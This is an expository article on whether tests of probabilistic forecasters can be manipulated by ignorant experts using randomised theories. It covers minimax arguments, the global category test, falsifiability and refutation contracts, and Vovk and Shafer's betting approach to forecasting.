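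Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires both players to have finitely many options, but there are infinitely many theories. Sandroni used a more general theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. With a fixed deadline, von Neumann's simpler theorem also suffices, because Bob has only finitely many options that differ in effect. If the test accepts two theories on exactly the same sequences, it makes no difference to Bob which he announces, and there are only finitely many sets of n-day sequences.

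This argument holds whichever parts of the theory Alice examines. Sandroni's theorem covers tests that use only the forecasts Bob makes along the way, but Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that he can also avoid rejection before any given deadline when Alice examines his whole theory.

The result depends mainly on the second step, which relies on Alice's demand that the test accept an expert under every law. Foster and Vohra suggest that the deeper reason for the result is that Nature gains no power by randomising. If Nature had a lottery that Bob could not beat, and announced it, he could use it as his forecast. The second step can fail if Alice assumes that only certain laws are possible, because a lottery over those laws may not be one of them.

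Olszewski and Sandroni point out, in their paper on future-independent tests, that the result doesn't require the expert to be honest. It is enough that someone who knows the law has some theory that is likely to pass, whether or not it is the true one. The result therefore applies to more tests. If Alice's test has a deadline and Bob cannot pass it with probability 95% on every sequence, then there is some law under which even a person who knows that law, and is willing to lie about it, cannot pass with probability 95%.

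### Tests without a deadline

Alice may prefer to test Bob indefinitely, rejecting him on any day when the evidence is strong enough against him. Sandroni's theorem shows that for every deadline, Bob has a lottery that will probably keep him from being rejected by then. But each deadline may require a different lottery, and Bob has to choose one at the start.

The minimax theorem can fail when both players have infinitely many options. Suppose Nature and Bob each name a whole number, and Bob wins if his is at least as large. If Nature draws its number by lottery and Bob knows the odds, he can name a number large enough to win with probability 99%. But if he doesn't know the odds, then whatever lottery he uses, Nature can name a number so large that he will almost certainly lose.

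Fan's theorem rules out such cases with two main conditions. The first is that Bob's set of lotteries is *compact*, which here means that any infinite series of them has a subseries that converges to a lottery he can also choose. The number game fails this condition, because naming 10, then 100, then 1,000 keeps getting better but approaches no choice available to him. The second is that the probability of rejection is *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that it can't jump up at the limit. If every lottery in a converging series fails with probability at most 5% on a given sequence, the same is true of their limit.

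Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once. Suppose that on the first day Alice rejects Bob if he gave exactly a 3% chance of rain and it rains, but not if he said 3.1%, 3.01%, 3.001% and so on. These forecasts approach 3%, but the risk of rejection jumps at 3% itself. We can remove the jump by treating any two different forecasts as far apart, however close the numbers are. But then these forecasts no longer approach anything, so compactness fails.

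Olszewski and Sandroni solved the problem for future-independent tests by allowing Bob only a finite list of forecasts each day. Because the list has no infinite series of different forecasts, they could treat all its entries as far apart and still keep compactness. Bob has a lottery for a deadline of one day, another for two days, and so on. Compactness ensures that some infinite series of these lotteries converges to a limit. Because the test is future-independent, whether it has rejected Bob by day 100, for example, depends only on his predictions up to that day, and there are finitely many possible sets of those predictions. The limit's chance of rejection by day 100 is therefore the limit of the other lotteries' chances, which are low for every lottery with a later deadline, so the limit's chance is low too. The same is true of every other day, so Bob can use the limit forever.

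With a finite list of forecasts, Bob may no longer be able to announce Nature's law exactly. He can't simply round every forecast to the nearest percentage point. If the true probability of rain is 50.5% every day and he says 51%, it will rain on 50.5% of days in the long run, which has probability zero under his theory. A test that accepts the true law could therefore reject the rounded one. To prevent this, the lists must get finer from day to day, quickly enough that rounding never changes the probability of any event by more than δ. For a δ of 1%, the condition in the proof holds if the rounding error is at most 0.0006 on the first day and halves every day after that. Bob's list then has more than 800 forecasts on the first day and about 900 billion a month later. His guarantee falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − δ, or from 95% to 94% in this case.

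The theorem covers calibration tests and tests that compare Bob with a rival. Suppose the rival copies Bob's forecasts but adds 0.1 to every forecast of 0.5 or less and subtracts 0.1 from every higher one. Alice requires that the rival's probability for the observed outcomes eventually become negligible compared with Bob's. If an expert forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin and 1,000 tosses produce 500 ones, the expert has given that sequence about 730 million times the probability that the rival did. But if Bob always says 0.5 and there are 600 ones, the rival has given the sequence about 560 million times the probability that Bob did. Although Bob doesn't know which way the outcomes will lean, he can choose his forecasts by a lottery that, on any sequence, will very probably lead him to give the outcomes far more probability than the rival does.

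Asking for forecasts further ahead does not help Alice if the horizon is limited. Olszewski and Sandroni's proof still works if she can reject Bob today because of what he predicts for the next ten days, or for any other period she fixes in advance. They summarise the result using three properties she might want: the test passes the truth, it is future-independent, and an ignorant forecaster cannot pass it. She can have any two, but not all three. For example, a test that rejects everyone has the last two. She can have the first and third if she gives up future-independence, but Bob must then give her his whole theory.

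### Verdicts that take forever

Under some tests, Alice needs Bob's whole infinite record to decide whether he passes. For example, she might pass him if his calibration score tends to zero and fail him otherwise. Whatever his score is on day 1,000, it could still improve or get worse. Shmaya extended the impossibility result to such tests when Bob gives one forecast a day. Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer had published a related result for daily forecasts in 2005.

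Shmaya's theorem applies to every *Borel* test. A test is Borel if one can build its verdict from conditions on finitely many days by combining them with "and", "or" and "not", countably many at a time. The condition "it rains infinitely often" qualifies, because it means for every day there is a later day with rain. Practically any test a statistician would write down is Borel.

The limiting argument for future-independent tests doesn't work here, because the record up to any given day may give no information about the verdict. Shmaya instead has Nature and Bob play a game over many days. Each day, Bob picks a forecast and Nature picks an outcome at the same time, and each then sees the other's choice. David Blackwell studied games of this form and conjectured that a version of the minimax theorem holds whenever their payoffs are Borel. Donald Martin proved the conjecture in 1998.

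To apply Martin's theorem, Shmaya must show that Bob does well when he knows Nature's strategy. Nature may now react to Bob's earlier forecasts, but Bob knows those too, so he can calculate and announce the odds of each day's outcome. Martin's theorem allows him only a countable list of moves, so he rounds the odds to fractions, more finely each day to keep the total effect small. He then passes with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes. Martin's theorem turns this into a lottery that works when he doesn't know Nature's strategy.

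The proof allows Nature to react to Bob's past forecasts, so his lottery also works when forecasts influence later events, such as when inflation forecasts affect the prices that firms set. The lottery only requires that each day's outcome not depend on the forecast he draws that day.

There is an exception if Alice uses a test that isn't Borel. Shmaya takes an uncountable set M of infinite sequences. Any law that gives each individual sequence probability zero, such as the law of a fair coin, also gives M probability zero. The test rejects Bob if the sequence that occurs is in M and his forecasts gave it probability zero. A true expert passes with probability one, because the test never rejects him on a sequence that has positive probability, and the other sequences in M together have probability zero.

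In Bob's case, averaging the theories in his lottery produces a single law, which can give positive probability to only countably many sequences. M has uncountably many, so it contains a sequence to which almost every theory Bob might draw gives probability zero. If that sequence occurs, he fails with probability one.

Alice can't use this test in practice, because the proof that a set like M exists relies on the axiom of choice, which gives no way to tell which sequences belong to the set. Shmaya also notes that in one version of set theory without that axiom, Bob can manipulate every test that passes the truth.

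A second exception uses an ordinary Borel test but a different kind of forecast. Each day, Alice asks Bob for the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days. He passes if his answers tend to 1 when it does and to 0 when it doesn't. A true expert's answers do this with probability one, but Bob can't guarantee more than an even chance of passing. Nature can keep the weather dry until Bob's lottery gives him at least a 50% chance of answering below one half, let it rain for a day, and then start again. If this goes on forever, it rains infinitely often, and Bob has at least a 50% chance of answering below one half infinitely many times. If one of the dry spells never ends, it rains only finitely often, and he has at least a 50% chance of answering one half or more infinitely many times. Alice could never announce a verdict, though, because any finite stretch of weather is consistent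 with both finitely many and infinitely many rainy days.

### When Bob does not know the test

All these theorems assume that Bob knows the test, or at least the odds with which Alice picks it. This knowledge matters in the urn example if Alice chooses between two tests by tossing a coin. Bob fails the first if the ball he ranked least likely comes out, and the second if the one he ranked second least likely does. If he uses his original lottery, giving one ball zero and leaving the others tied, ball 1 will nearly always be second from the bottom, and he will nearly always fail the second test if it comes out. But if he knows about the coin toss, he can put all 100 balls in a random order and give them slightly different probabilities, all close to 1%. Every ball then has a 1% chance of being in each position, so he passes with probability 99% whichever test she uses.

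The same holds whenever Alice secretly draws a test at random and Bob knows the odds. If every test she might draw passes true experts, then so does the random mixture, and the minimax proof still works with Bob's payoff set to his chance of passing the test she draws.

Running several known tests together doesn't help her either. Suppose she has ten tests with deadlines, each of which wrongly fails an expert at most 0.5% of the time. Together they make a single test that fails an expert at most 5% of the time, so Bob can pass all ten with probability 95%.

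Choosing a theory by lottery stops working for Bob when the list of tests is long enough. Suppose the forecasts cover ten days, with 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and Alice has one test for each sequence. Each test rejects Bob only if its sequence occurs and his theory gave that sequence a probability below 5%, so it passes the truth with probability at least 95%. But a theory can give a probability of 5% or more to at most 20 sequences. So whatever lottery Bob uses, there is a sequence for which his chance of drawing a theory that gives it 5% or more is at most 20 in 1,024, or about 2%. If Alice has chosen the test for that sequence and the sequence occurs, Bob almost certainly fails.

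Olszewski and Sandroni use an infinite version of this example to prove that no single lottery protects Bob against every future-independent test. As the sequences get longer, their number grows without limit and Bob's 2% shrinks to zero.

Alice can't reliably catch Bob by drawing one of her 1,024 tests at random. Whatever sequence occurs, she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having drawn the test for it, and Bob automatically passes all the others. To catch him, she would have to guess the outcomes in advance.

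In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni find the same contrast in a family of likelihood-ratio tests from which Alice draws one at random. She almost always draws a test that Bob is sure to fail on some sequences. Yet he can choose his lottery so that he will probably pass, whichever sequence occurs. They think this probability of passing is what matters, because Bob knows the odds of both draws and is uncertain only about the outcomes. The sequences on which he is sure to fail would matter more if Nature could see which test Alice drew before choosing the outcomes.

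Olszewski and Sandroni show that when Alice chooses a test and Bob simultaneously chooses a theory, the game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that are each best against the other. Each player does well by anticipating the other, as in the game of naming the larger number. Keeping her test secret can therefore protect Alice only as long as Bob misjudges how she chooses it, and it gives her little protection if she uses the same tests as everyone else in her field.

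### What the proofs leave out

Like Hart's proof, these show that Bob has a lottery that works, but they don't identify it. For a ten-day test, he could in principle find one by linear programming, a standard method for solving finite games. The game has 1,024 rows, one for each sequence, and a column for each set of sequences on which the test might accept a theory. There could be up to 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets, a number with 309 digits. Some best lottery uses at most 1,024 theories, but the minimax theorem doesn't specify which ones.

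Bob's task is harder without a deadline, because the limit lottery for future-independent tests comes from an infinite series of other lotteries that he would have to find first. Shmaya says that his proof is not constructive, and contrasts it with Lehrer's work on checking rules, which builds the forecasting rule explicitly. Calibration is unusual in having a simple recipe, which is to choose between two neighbouring forecasts. For an arbitrary test, Bob knows that a winning lottery exists but may have no practical way to find it, and Alice can try to design tests that exploit this.

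## Tests that examine predictions for events that have not happened

Alice can get around the theorem on future-independent tests if Bob has to hand over his whole theory at the start. She can then use predictions like the earlier one that if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after. If tomorrow is dry, she will never be able to check this prediction, but she can still use it to decide which outcomes will count against the theory.

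Bob needs a formula or a program to generate his forecasts, because a theory of 30 days of weather contains more than a billion of them, one for each history that could arise. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, point out that Alice can't use this kind of test on someone who "feels in their bones" what each day's weather will be but has no theory of it. But she can have a test that passes the truth and that Bob can't manipulate. Their article, published in a journal in 2006, gave the first proof that such a test exists.

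### Small sets of sequences

Dekel and Feinberg wanted each theory to pass only on a small set of sequences, so that wrong theories would seldom pass. They couldn't measure size by probability, because Alice doesn't know the true law, so they used a notion of size from topology. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if any finite history can be followed by a run of outcomes after which the sequence cannot belong to the set. For example, the set of sequences in which the share of wet days stays between 40% and 60% from day 100 onwards is nowhere dense, because a long enough dry spell will take the share below 40% whatever the weather has been so far. If the first 100 days are all wet, 151 dry days are enough. A *first-category set* is a countable union of nowhere-dense sets. One example is the set of sequences in which the share stays between 40% and 60% from some day onwards, where that day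 can differ between sequences.

A set can be small in this sense and still be very probable. Tosses of a fair coin belong to the set in the last example with probability one. Dekel and Feinberg show that every law gives probability one to some first-category set. Alice can therefore accept each theory only on a set of this kind and still pass the true one. Any particular wrong theory then fails with probability one, unless the true law belongs to a certain first-category set of laws. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because the fair-coin theory has to pass on some sequence s, and if the true law produces s for certain, the theory passes although it is wrong.

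Bob can still manipulate some of these tests by drawing his theory at random. To stop him, Dekel and Feinberg assumed the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the usual axioms. If it holds, there is an uncountable set L that contains only countably many sequences from any first-category set. Alice starts with one of the tests above and changes its verdicts on the sequences in L, so that a theory passes on one of them only if it gave that sequence positive probability. A true expert is still as likely to pass, because the change removes only countably many sequences from his acceptance set, each of probability zero. Bob is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences in L, for the same reason as in the non-Borel test,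 which Shmaya adapted from this one.

Alice couldn't run this test, because nobody can say which sequences are in L. In Olszewski and Sandroni's example, Bob says that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, and the data turn out to be 0 on every third day and 1 on all other days. They say no researcher could determine whether the test rejects him.

### The global category test

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni) replaced this with a test that has an explicit formula and doesn't need the continuum hypothesis. Alice starts with a list of sequences s¹, s², s³, … that is *dense*, meaning that every finite history is the beginning of some sequence on the list. She can use all the sequences with only finitely many wet days, because any finite history followed by endless dry weather is one of them.

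She then uses Bob's theory P to draw a neighbourhood around each sequence on the list, at every level of strictness k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Let t(i, k, P) be the first day t for which

P{sequences that match sⁱ for the first t days but depart from it later} ≤ 1/2^(k+i).

Such a day always exists because this probability shrinks to zero as t grows. The neighbourhood of sⁱ at level k contains every sequence that matches sⁱ up to day t(i, k, P). Here are the first few neighbourhoods at level 5 if Bob's theory is a fair coin.

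| Place on the list | Sequence | Days the data must match | Probability under Bob's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always dry | 6 | 1/64 |
| 2 | Wet on day 1 only | 7 | 1/128 |
| 3 | Wet on day 2 only | 8 | 1/256 |
| 4 | Wet on days 1 and 2 only | 9 | 1/512 |

Bob fails if the observed sequence is not on the list itself but lies in at least one neighbourhood at every level.

A true expert passes with probability one. His chance of landing in any level-k neighbourhood, other than on a listed sequence, is at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2^k. To fail, he would have to land in one at every level, so his chance of failing is at most 1/2^k for every k. Since 1/2^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, that chance must be zero.

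Now suppose Bob draws his theory at random. For any sequence sⁱ and any level, each theory P he might draw has its own date t(i, k, P), so Alice can choose a date that almost certainly comes no earlier than the drawn theory's. She can choose these dates so that the chance of any exception, over all the sequences and levels together, is at most 1%. Nature can then defeat Bob without seeing his draw. It keeps the weather dry until Alice's date for the always-dry sequence at level 1, then lets it rain for a day. The history so far, followed by endless dry weather, is another sequence on the list, so Nature keeps the weather dry until Alice's date for that sequence at level 2, lets it rain again, and so on. Bob fails on the resulting sequence with probability at least 99%.

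Many other sequences work equally well. A sequence escapes only if it avoids all these smaller neighbourhoods at some level or is on the list. The sequences that avoid them at a given level form a nowhere-dense set, because after any history a long enough dry spell leads into one of the neighbourhoods. The escaping sequences therefore form a first-category set. Repeating the argument with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on in place of 1% adds only countably many more nowhere-dense sets. So for any lottery, Bob is certain to fail on all sequences outside some first-category set. Sequences outside that set exist, because a theorem of René Baire implies that a first-category set can't contain every sequence.

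Alice needs Bob's predictions for later dates to calculate t(i, k, P). Suppose Bob is choosing between two theories. Both give a 50% chance that the first 100 days are dry, and 3 chances in 10 million that the first rain then falls on day 101. Under the "now or never" theory, it will never rain if day 101 is dry. Under the "some day" theory, the first rain is equally likely on each of the million days after day 100, for a total chance of 30%. If the first rain falls on day 101, the data lie in the level-5 neighbourhood of the always-dry sequence under the "now or never" theory but not under the "some day" theory, even though both gave the same forecasts up to that point.

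If Alice counted the listed sequence sⁱ itself when she measured the probability of its neighbourhood, Bob could make sure he never failed by giving every sequence on the list some positive probability. He could give 1/2 to s¹, 1/6 to s², 1/12 to s³, and so on, with 1/(i(i + 1)) going to sⁱ. The probabilities would then never fall low enough for a neighbourhood to form.

With the list above, the test accepts Bob when he predicts a fair coin and the data are 0 on every third day. Under the fair-coin theory, data can enter a neighbourhood only through runs of at least two 0s in a row, and this pattern has none. The global category test can therefore miss a pattern that any calibration test would catch, since Bob said 0.5 every day and the outcome was 1 on two thirds of the days. Olszewski and Sandroni suggest combining it with other tests. A true expert fails it with probability zero, so adding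 it to another test doesn't raise his chance of failing, and Bob can't manipulate the combination.

They also turn it into a likelihood-ratio test. Alice builds a rival theory from Bob's by moving probability towards the outcomes he thought unlikely. She rejects him if the ratio of the rival's probability for the data to his becomes arbitrarily large.

### Rejecting and accepting in finite time

Alice can't reach a verdict in finite time if it depends on every level, but she can use a single level instead. At level 5, she rejects Bob as soon as the data have matched some sⁱ for the required number of days and then depart from it. This test is stricter than the full one, so Bob still fails on all but a first-category set of sequences, always after finitely many days. A true expert now fails with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Olszewski and Sandroni show that any test that passes the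 truth has a stricter version whose rejections all come in finite time, and that this version can raise a true expert's risk of failing by as little as Alice likes.

If every acceptance comes at a finite date, Bob can manipulate the test even when Alice uses his whole theory. To defeat him in the global category test, Nature chooses a dry spell too long for his lottery. But Bob passes if the weather stays dry forever, because that sequence is on the list, so Nature has no best choice, as in the game of naming whole numbers. When acceptances come at finite dates, if Bob passes on endless dry weather, he has already passed by some date, so he also passes if the rain comes after that. This is the continuity that Fan's minimax theorem requires, and the theorem gives Bob a winning lottery. Dekel and Feinberg similarly point out that accepting a wrong theory on day 1,000 means accepting it for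 every possible continuation, including those that the theory makes nearly impossible.

Alice can therefore expose Bob in finite time, but she can't certify him in finite time without also certifying ignorant forecasters. She also can't say in advance how long exposing him will take, because Bob has a suitable lottery for any deadline. Against the level-5 test he doesn't need a lottery. If he wants to be safe for 1,000 days, he puts the possible 1,000-day histories in the order in which they first appear on Alice's list, gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and treats all later days as tosses of a fair coin. The first 1,000 outcomes of sⁱ then have a probability of at least 1/2^i, which is 32 times too high for a neighbourhood to form, so he can't fail before day 1,001. Alice might catch this theory by adding a calibration test, but Bob could then use a lottery designed for the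 combined test.

Bob can't extend this protection indefinitely. Under a future-independent test, the lotteries for longer and longer deadlines have a limit that protects him forever. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that when Alice uses his whole theory, the limit can give him almost no protection on some sequences once enough time has passed, even though each lottery in the series protects him on every sequence up to its own deadline. He has to decide at the start how long he wants to last, and he may fail if Alice keeps testing him after that.

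### How likely Bob is to fail

Bob is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences, but that doesn't make his failure likely. If a fair coin decides whether each day is wet, for example, the sequences in which the share of wet days so far keeps leaving the range from 40% to 60% form a topologically large set with probability zero. Dekel and Feinberg prove that Bob must fail their test on a certain set of sequences, but that set has probability zero under every law that gives each sequence probability zero.

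Bob can also pass without knowing the true law if he can narrow it down to a finite list. Suppose he thinks the weather follows one of ten laws but has no idea which. He can announce their average. The global category test rejects this average on a set of sequences that has probability zero under the average, and therefore under each of the ten laws. So Bob passes with probability one if any of the ten is true.

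If a test can fail a true expert 5% of the time, averaging ten laws only guarantees that Bob's risk is at most 50% under each of them. Olszewski and Sandroni show that he can do much better with a lottery. For any finite list of laws, he can pass with probability close to 95% on a set of sequences, and he can make the probability of that set as close to one as he likes under every law on the list. This holds for every test that passes a true expert with probability 95%, however much data Alice has.

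Dekel and Feinberg were uneasy about their result because it doesn't require a series of events. The same proof works if the data are a single number between 0 and 1, measured to infinitely many decimal places. They thought it "perhaps too strong" that Alice could assess a probability law from one observation, and they recommended studying cases where she can rule out some laws in advance.

The global category test deters an ignorant forecaster who judges his prospects by the worst possible sequence of outcomes, but a less pessimistic one may still take the test. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail it, or that a theory that passes must be close to the true law. They add that the test may have undesirable properties that nobody has studied yet, and say they are "not confidently advocating" its use.

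### Predicting an event that no date can settle

Alice can make manipulation difficult without seeing Bob's whole theory. In Shmaya's test, she asks him each day for the probability that there will be infinitely many rainy days. Questions with a finite horizon wouldn't help her, even if she varied the horizon in response to past outcomes and forecasts, because Shmaya shows that Bob can manipulate any such test that is Borel and passes the truth. Some questions about the whole infinite future are also easy for him. If Alice asks whether it will ever rain, he can answer 0 until it rains and 1 from then on, and his answers will always settle on the truth. No such rule works for infinitely many rainy days, because whatever the weather has been so far, it may still rain infinitely often or never again.

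## Falsifiability and the principle of judging only realised forecasts

Alice can catch Bob with the global category test because she uses his predictions for weather that never happened. Prequential tests use only the forecasts he made and the outcomes that followed, and Dawid's *prequential principle* is that every test of a forecaster should do the same. Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the name combines "predictive" and "sequential".

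One reason for the principle is that some forecasters have no theory to examine, like the weather forecaster in Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999) who just gives a probability of rain each day. Even a forecaster with a rule may be unable to turn it into the kind of theory that Alice wants. In *The diachronic Bayesian* (2024), Vovk points out that by the second morning a national weather service has learned far more than whether it rained on the first day, because data keep arriving from stations worldwide. Its forecast depends on all these data, so it can't list in advance what it would forecast after each history of wet and dry days.

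Predictions that were never issued as daily forecasts can also mislead Alice. Suppose she compares the share of wet days with the probabilities that Bob's theory gave those days before he had seen any weather. Dawid and Vovk use this criterion as an example of one that breaks the principle. Suppose also that a coin toss decides whether it will rain every day or never, and that Bob, a true expert, knows this. At the start he gives every day a 50% chance of rain. The share of wet days will be 0 or 1, so he is certain to fail. But he learns the result of the toss from the first day's weather, so from the second day onwards his daily forecasts are all 0% or all 100%, and all correct.

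Alice often doesn't need the rest of the theory. A statistician normally has to know the whole law behind the forecasts to calculate how surprising a result is, but Dawid and Vovk show that for many tests this dependence disappears as the data accumulate. They call this the strong prequential principle. For example, Alice can add up p(1 − p) for Bob's forecasts and stop when the total reaches 100. If his forecasts are right, the difference between the number of wet days and the sum of his forecasts will be roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10, whatever law he used. If he said 0.3 every day, she would stop on day 477, when his forecasts would add up to about 143 wet days. If 168 days had been wet, the the difference would be 2.5 standard deviations, and a true expert would miss by at least that much only about 1.3% of the time.

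The manipulability theorems show that Bob can manipulate every ordinary test that obeys the principle and passes the truth, so Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that Alice has to give up the principle if she wants a test he can't manipulate. They also mention ways the conflict may lessen. If Alice can rule out some theories in advance, she may be able to catch Bob from his daily forecasts alone. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that obeys the principle but takes a very demanding computation to manipulate. Dawid's reasons for the principle are still good when the forecaster is honest and Alice only wants to know how well his forecasts did, but they matter less when she wants to find out whether Bob knows anything.

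### Paying for theories that data could refute

According to Dawid's page at the University of Cambridge, prequential analysis grew out of his emphasis on observable quantities and on inferences that data could falsify. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion for telling science from other ideas. He argued that a scientific statement must be one that data could conclusively refute. His main example was "All swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, though no number of white swans can prove it. American courts also use the criterion, for instance when deciding which expert testimony to admit.

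Popper knew that probability statements fit his strict standard of falsifiability badly. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) keeps that standard and examines whether it would deter Bob. It defines a theory as falsifiable if, after every finite history, the theory gives probability zero to some finite continuation. Alice offers Bob the same kind of deal as before, with a reward for delivering such a theory and a penalty if an event the theory ruled out ever happens. If he simply picked one theory, the outcomes would contradict it in the worst case, so any penalty larger than the reward would deter him.

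But Bob can use a lottery again. He divides the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on, and for each block he picks at random one sequence that his theory will rule out. He forecasts 0.5 every day, unless the outcomes have matched the chosen sequence on every day of a block but the last. Then he forecasts with certainty that the last day will break the match. His theory is falsifiable, because there is always a later block in which the ruled-out sequence could occur. But whatever the weather does, the chance that it matches the ruled-out sequence is 1/1,024 in the first block, 1/2,048 in the second, and so on, so the chance that it ever does is at most 1/512. If the penalty is 100 times the reward, his expected payoff is still at least 80% of the reward. If Alice makes the penalty harsher, he can start with a longer block, such as 20 days, which brings his risk below 1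 in 500,000.

The falsifiability requirement can also lead a true expert to misstate a correct theory. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, every history is possible, so the expert can collect the reward only by ruling out something that could happen.

Alice could instead pay Bob for success. In what Olszewski and Sandroni call a *verification contract*, Bob may pay a fee at the start, but all later payments go from Alice to him. They show that an ignorant Bob will accept any such contract that a true expert accepts, provided that the payments change continuously with the theory and the data, which limits what can be at stake in the distant future. Bob also has no reason to become an expert. Suppose Alice pays $1,000 if the data turn out to be consistent with Bob's theory, which has a 95% probability if the theory is true. If Bob finds out the true law, he can expect $950, less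 the cost of the research. But he can guarantee himself an expected payment as close to $950 as he likes by choosing his theory at random, so he will skip the research even if it costs only a dollar.

In a *refutation contract*, Alice pays Bob at the start and all later payments go from Bob to her. The contract for falsifiable theories is of this type, but Alice can choose a better reason to penalize Bob, and Olszewski and Sandroni construct one from Popper's swans. Alice and Bob see one swan a day, and Alice penalizes Bob if the first m swans are all white and a swan of another colour appears later. Under any theory, the probability of this event tends to zero as m grows, so Alice can use Bob's theory to find an m that makes it at most 1%. She pays him 0.02 for the theory and sets the penalty at 1.

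For example, if Bob's theory is that each swan is white with probability 99%, independently of the others, then m is 459. A true expert expects to gain at least 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob can draw his theory from a lottery, but for any lottery there is a number of days N such that the theory he draws has an m of at most N with probability at least 98%. If all the swans are white through day N and a black one follows, his expected payoff is at most 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so he refuses the contract if he judges it by the worst case.

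Olszewski and Sandroni take this as support for Popper's view that refutation is a better guide than verification, although Popper's own criterion doesn't separate the two kinds of Bob. The black swan need not contradict Bob's theory, which may have given it a small chance. Their contract also breaks Dawid's principle. The probability of the event is the chance that the first m swans are white minus the chance that every swan is white. Alice can calculate this only if she knows what Bob would have forecast during an endless run of white swans, which didn't occur.

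The contract deters only a very cautious Bob. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that he loses only if a black swan appears after a long run of white ones. If one appears early enough, or never appears, he keeps the 0.02.

Simpler requirements are enough under some conditions. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability does help to identify worthless theories if a true expert can acquire more information. For example, someone who can find out which colour is missing from an urn can accept a penalty that would deter someone who has to pick a colour at random. *Claim Validation* (2014) returns to David Hume's doubt that any amount of evidence could establish a claim like the one about swans. Experts who are allowed to remain sceptical forever can evade rejection, but Alice can test and reject them if she requires them to treat a claim as probably true once there is enough evidence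 for it.

### Betting against the forecaster

Vovk and Glenn Shafer interpret the same mathematics more optimistically and test forecasts by betting. A player called Sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and treats each of Bob's forecasts as a price. If Bob says 0.5, Sceptic can buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if it rains, at 0.5 each, as long as he never risks going into debt. If Bob's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, and the chance that Sceptic ever multiplies his capital by 20 is at most 1/20. A larger gain is therefore stronger evidence against Bob.

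Suppose Bob says 0.5 every day, and Sceptic believes that the chance of rain is 0.6. Each day Sceptic buys 4 × (0.6 − p) tickets per unit of capital, where p is Bob's forecast. At a price of 0.5 he buys 0.4 tickets per unit, so his capital grows by 20% if it rains and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. If 120 of the first 200 days are wet, he turns one unit of capital into 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56. This is also how many times more probable the data are under a forecast of 0.6 than under 0.5. Dawid and Vovk point out that Sceptic's capital in a case like this is a likelihood ratio.

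Betting can also test predictions for later days. In Vovk's recent version, Bob gives new probabilities for the whole remaining period every morning, and Sceptic can resell his old tickets at the new prices. If Bob gives Wednesday a 30% chance of rain on Monday and raises it to 60% on Tuesday, Sceptic can resell a ticket he bought on Monday at a profit of 0.3 before anyone knows whether it will rain on Wednesday. One revision proves little, because Bob may have received new data. But if Sceptic can regularly predict the direction of the revisions, he will get rich.

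If Bob knows Sceptic's strategy, he can defend himself. In the example, he can forecast 0.6, a price at which Sceptic buys nothing. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, calls this approach *defensive forecasting*, and it works against several Sceptics at once. Suppose a second Sceptic has a capital of 2 and has noticed that it usually rains after two dry days. Today is such a day, so he believes that the chance of rain is 0.9 and bets by the same formula with 0.9 in place of 0.6. Bob looks for a price at which the two bets cancel out:

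1 × 4 × (0.6 − p) + 2 × 4 × (0.9 − p) = 0.

The solution is p = 0.8. At that price the first Sceptic sells 0.8 tickets and the second buys 0.8. If it rains, the first has 0.84 left and the second has 2.16. If it stays dry, they have 1.64 and 1.36. The total is 3 in both cases and will stay 3 if Bob keeps forecasting this way, so neither Sceptic can ever have more than 3. Bob's forecast is the average of their two beliefs, weighted by their capital. The Sceptic with better beliefs tends to gain capital, and Bob's forecasts then move towards his beliefs.

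As with smooth calibration, Bob doesn't need to randomise his forecasts. If the Sceptics' total bet changes continuously with the price, there is always a price, possibly 0 or 1, at which they can't make a combined gain.

Vovk uses this method to turn laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. For a law such as the law of large numbers, there is a betting strategy that makes Sceptic rich if the outcomes violate the law, and Bob can make his forecasts by defending himself against that strategy. On this view, the theorems that worried economists show how to make good forecasts from past data alone. Such forecasts can help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella, though they are only guaranteed to be good against the listed strategies. They don't help Alice decide whether to pay Bob, because she could have run the same algorithm herself.

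### Whether passing means being close to the truth

Bob's forecasts can share a property with the true probabilities and still be far from them. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on odd days and 10% on even days. If Bob says 50% every day, he will be calibrated in the long run but wrong by 40 percentage points every day. Olszewski and Sandroni stress that strategic forecasts need only have the properties that a particular test examines, and may never approach the true probabilities.

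Alice would catch this Bob with a checking rule that marks the odd days, and adding more rules forces his forecasts closer to the truth. Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showed in 1999 that forecasts merge, meaning they converge to the true probabilities, exactly when they are calibrated under a rich enough set of checking rules. Dawid had proved in 1985 that if two forecasters are both calibrated on enough subsequences of days, their forecasts must eventually agree.

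If the true probability of rain is above 0.6 but Bob's forecast is below 0.4 on infinitely many days, the share of those days that are wet will be at least 0.6 in the long run, so Bob can't be calibrated on them. If he passes a rule that marks exactly these days, there can therefore be only finitely many of them.

Alice can't write down this rule without knowing the true probabilities, but she can use a list of rules long enough to contain it. If a computer could calculate the true probabilities, a list of all the checking rules that a computer could carry out is long enough. If Bob passes them all, his forecasts will therefore end up close to the true probabilities, even if he knew nothing at the start, but Alice can't tell how long this will take.

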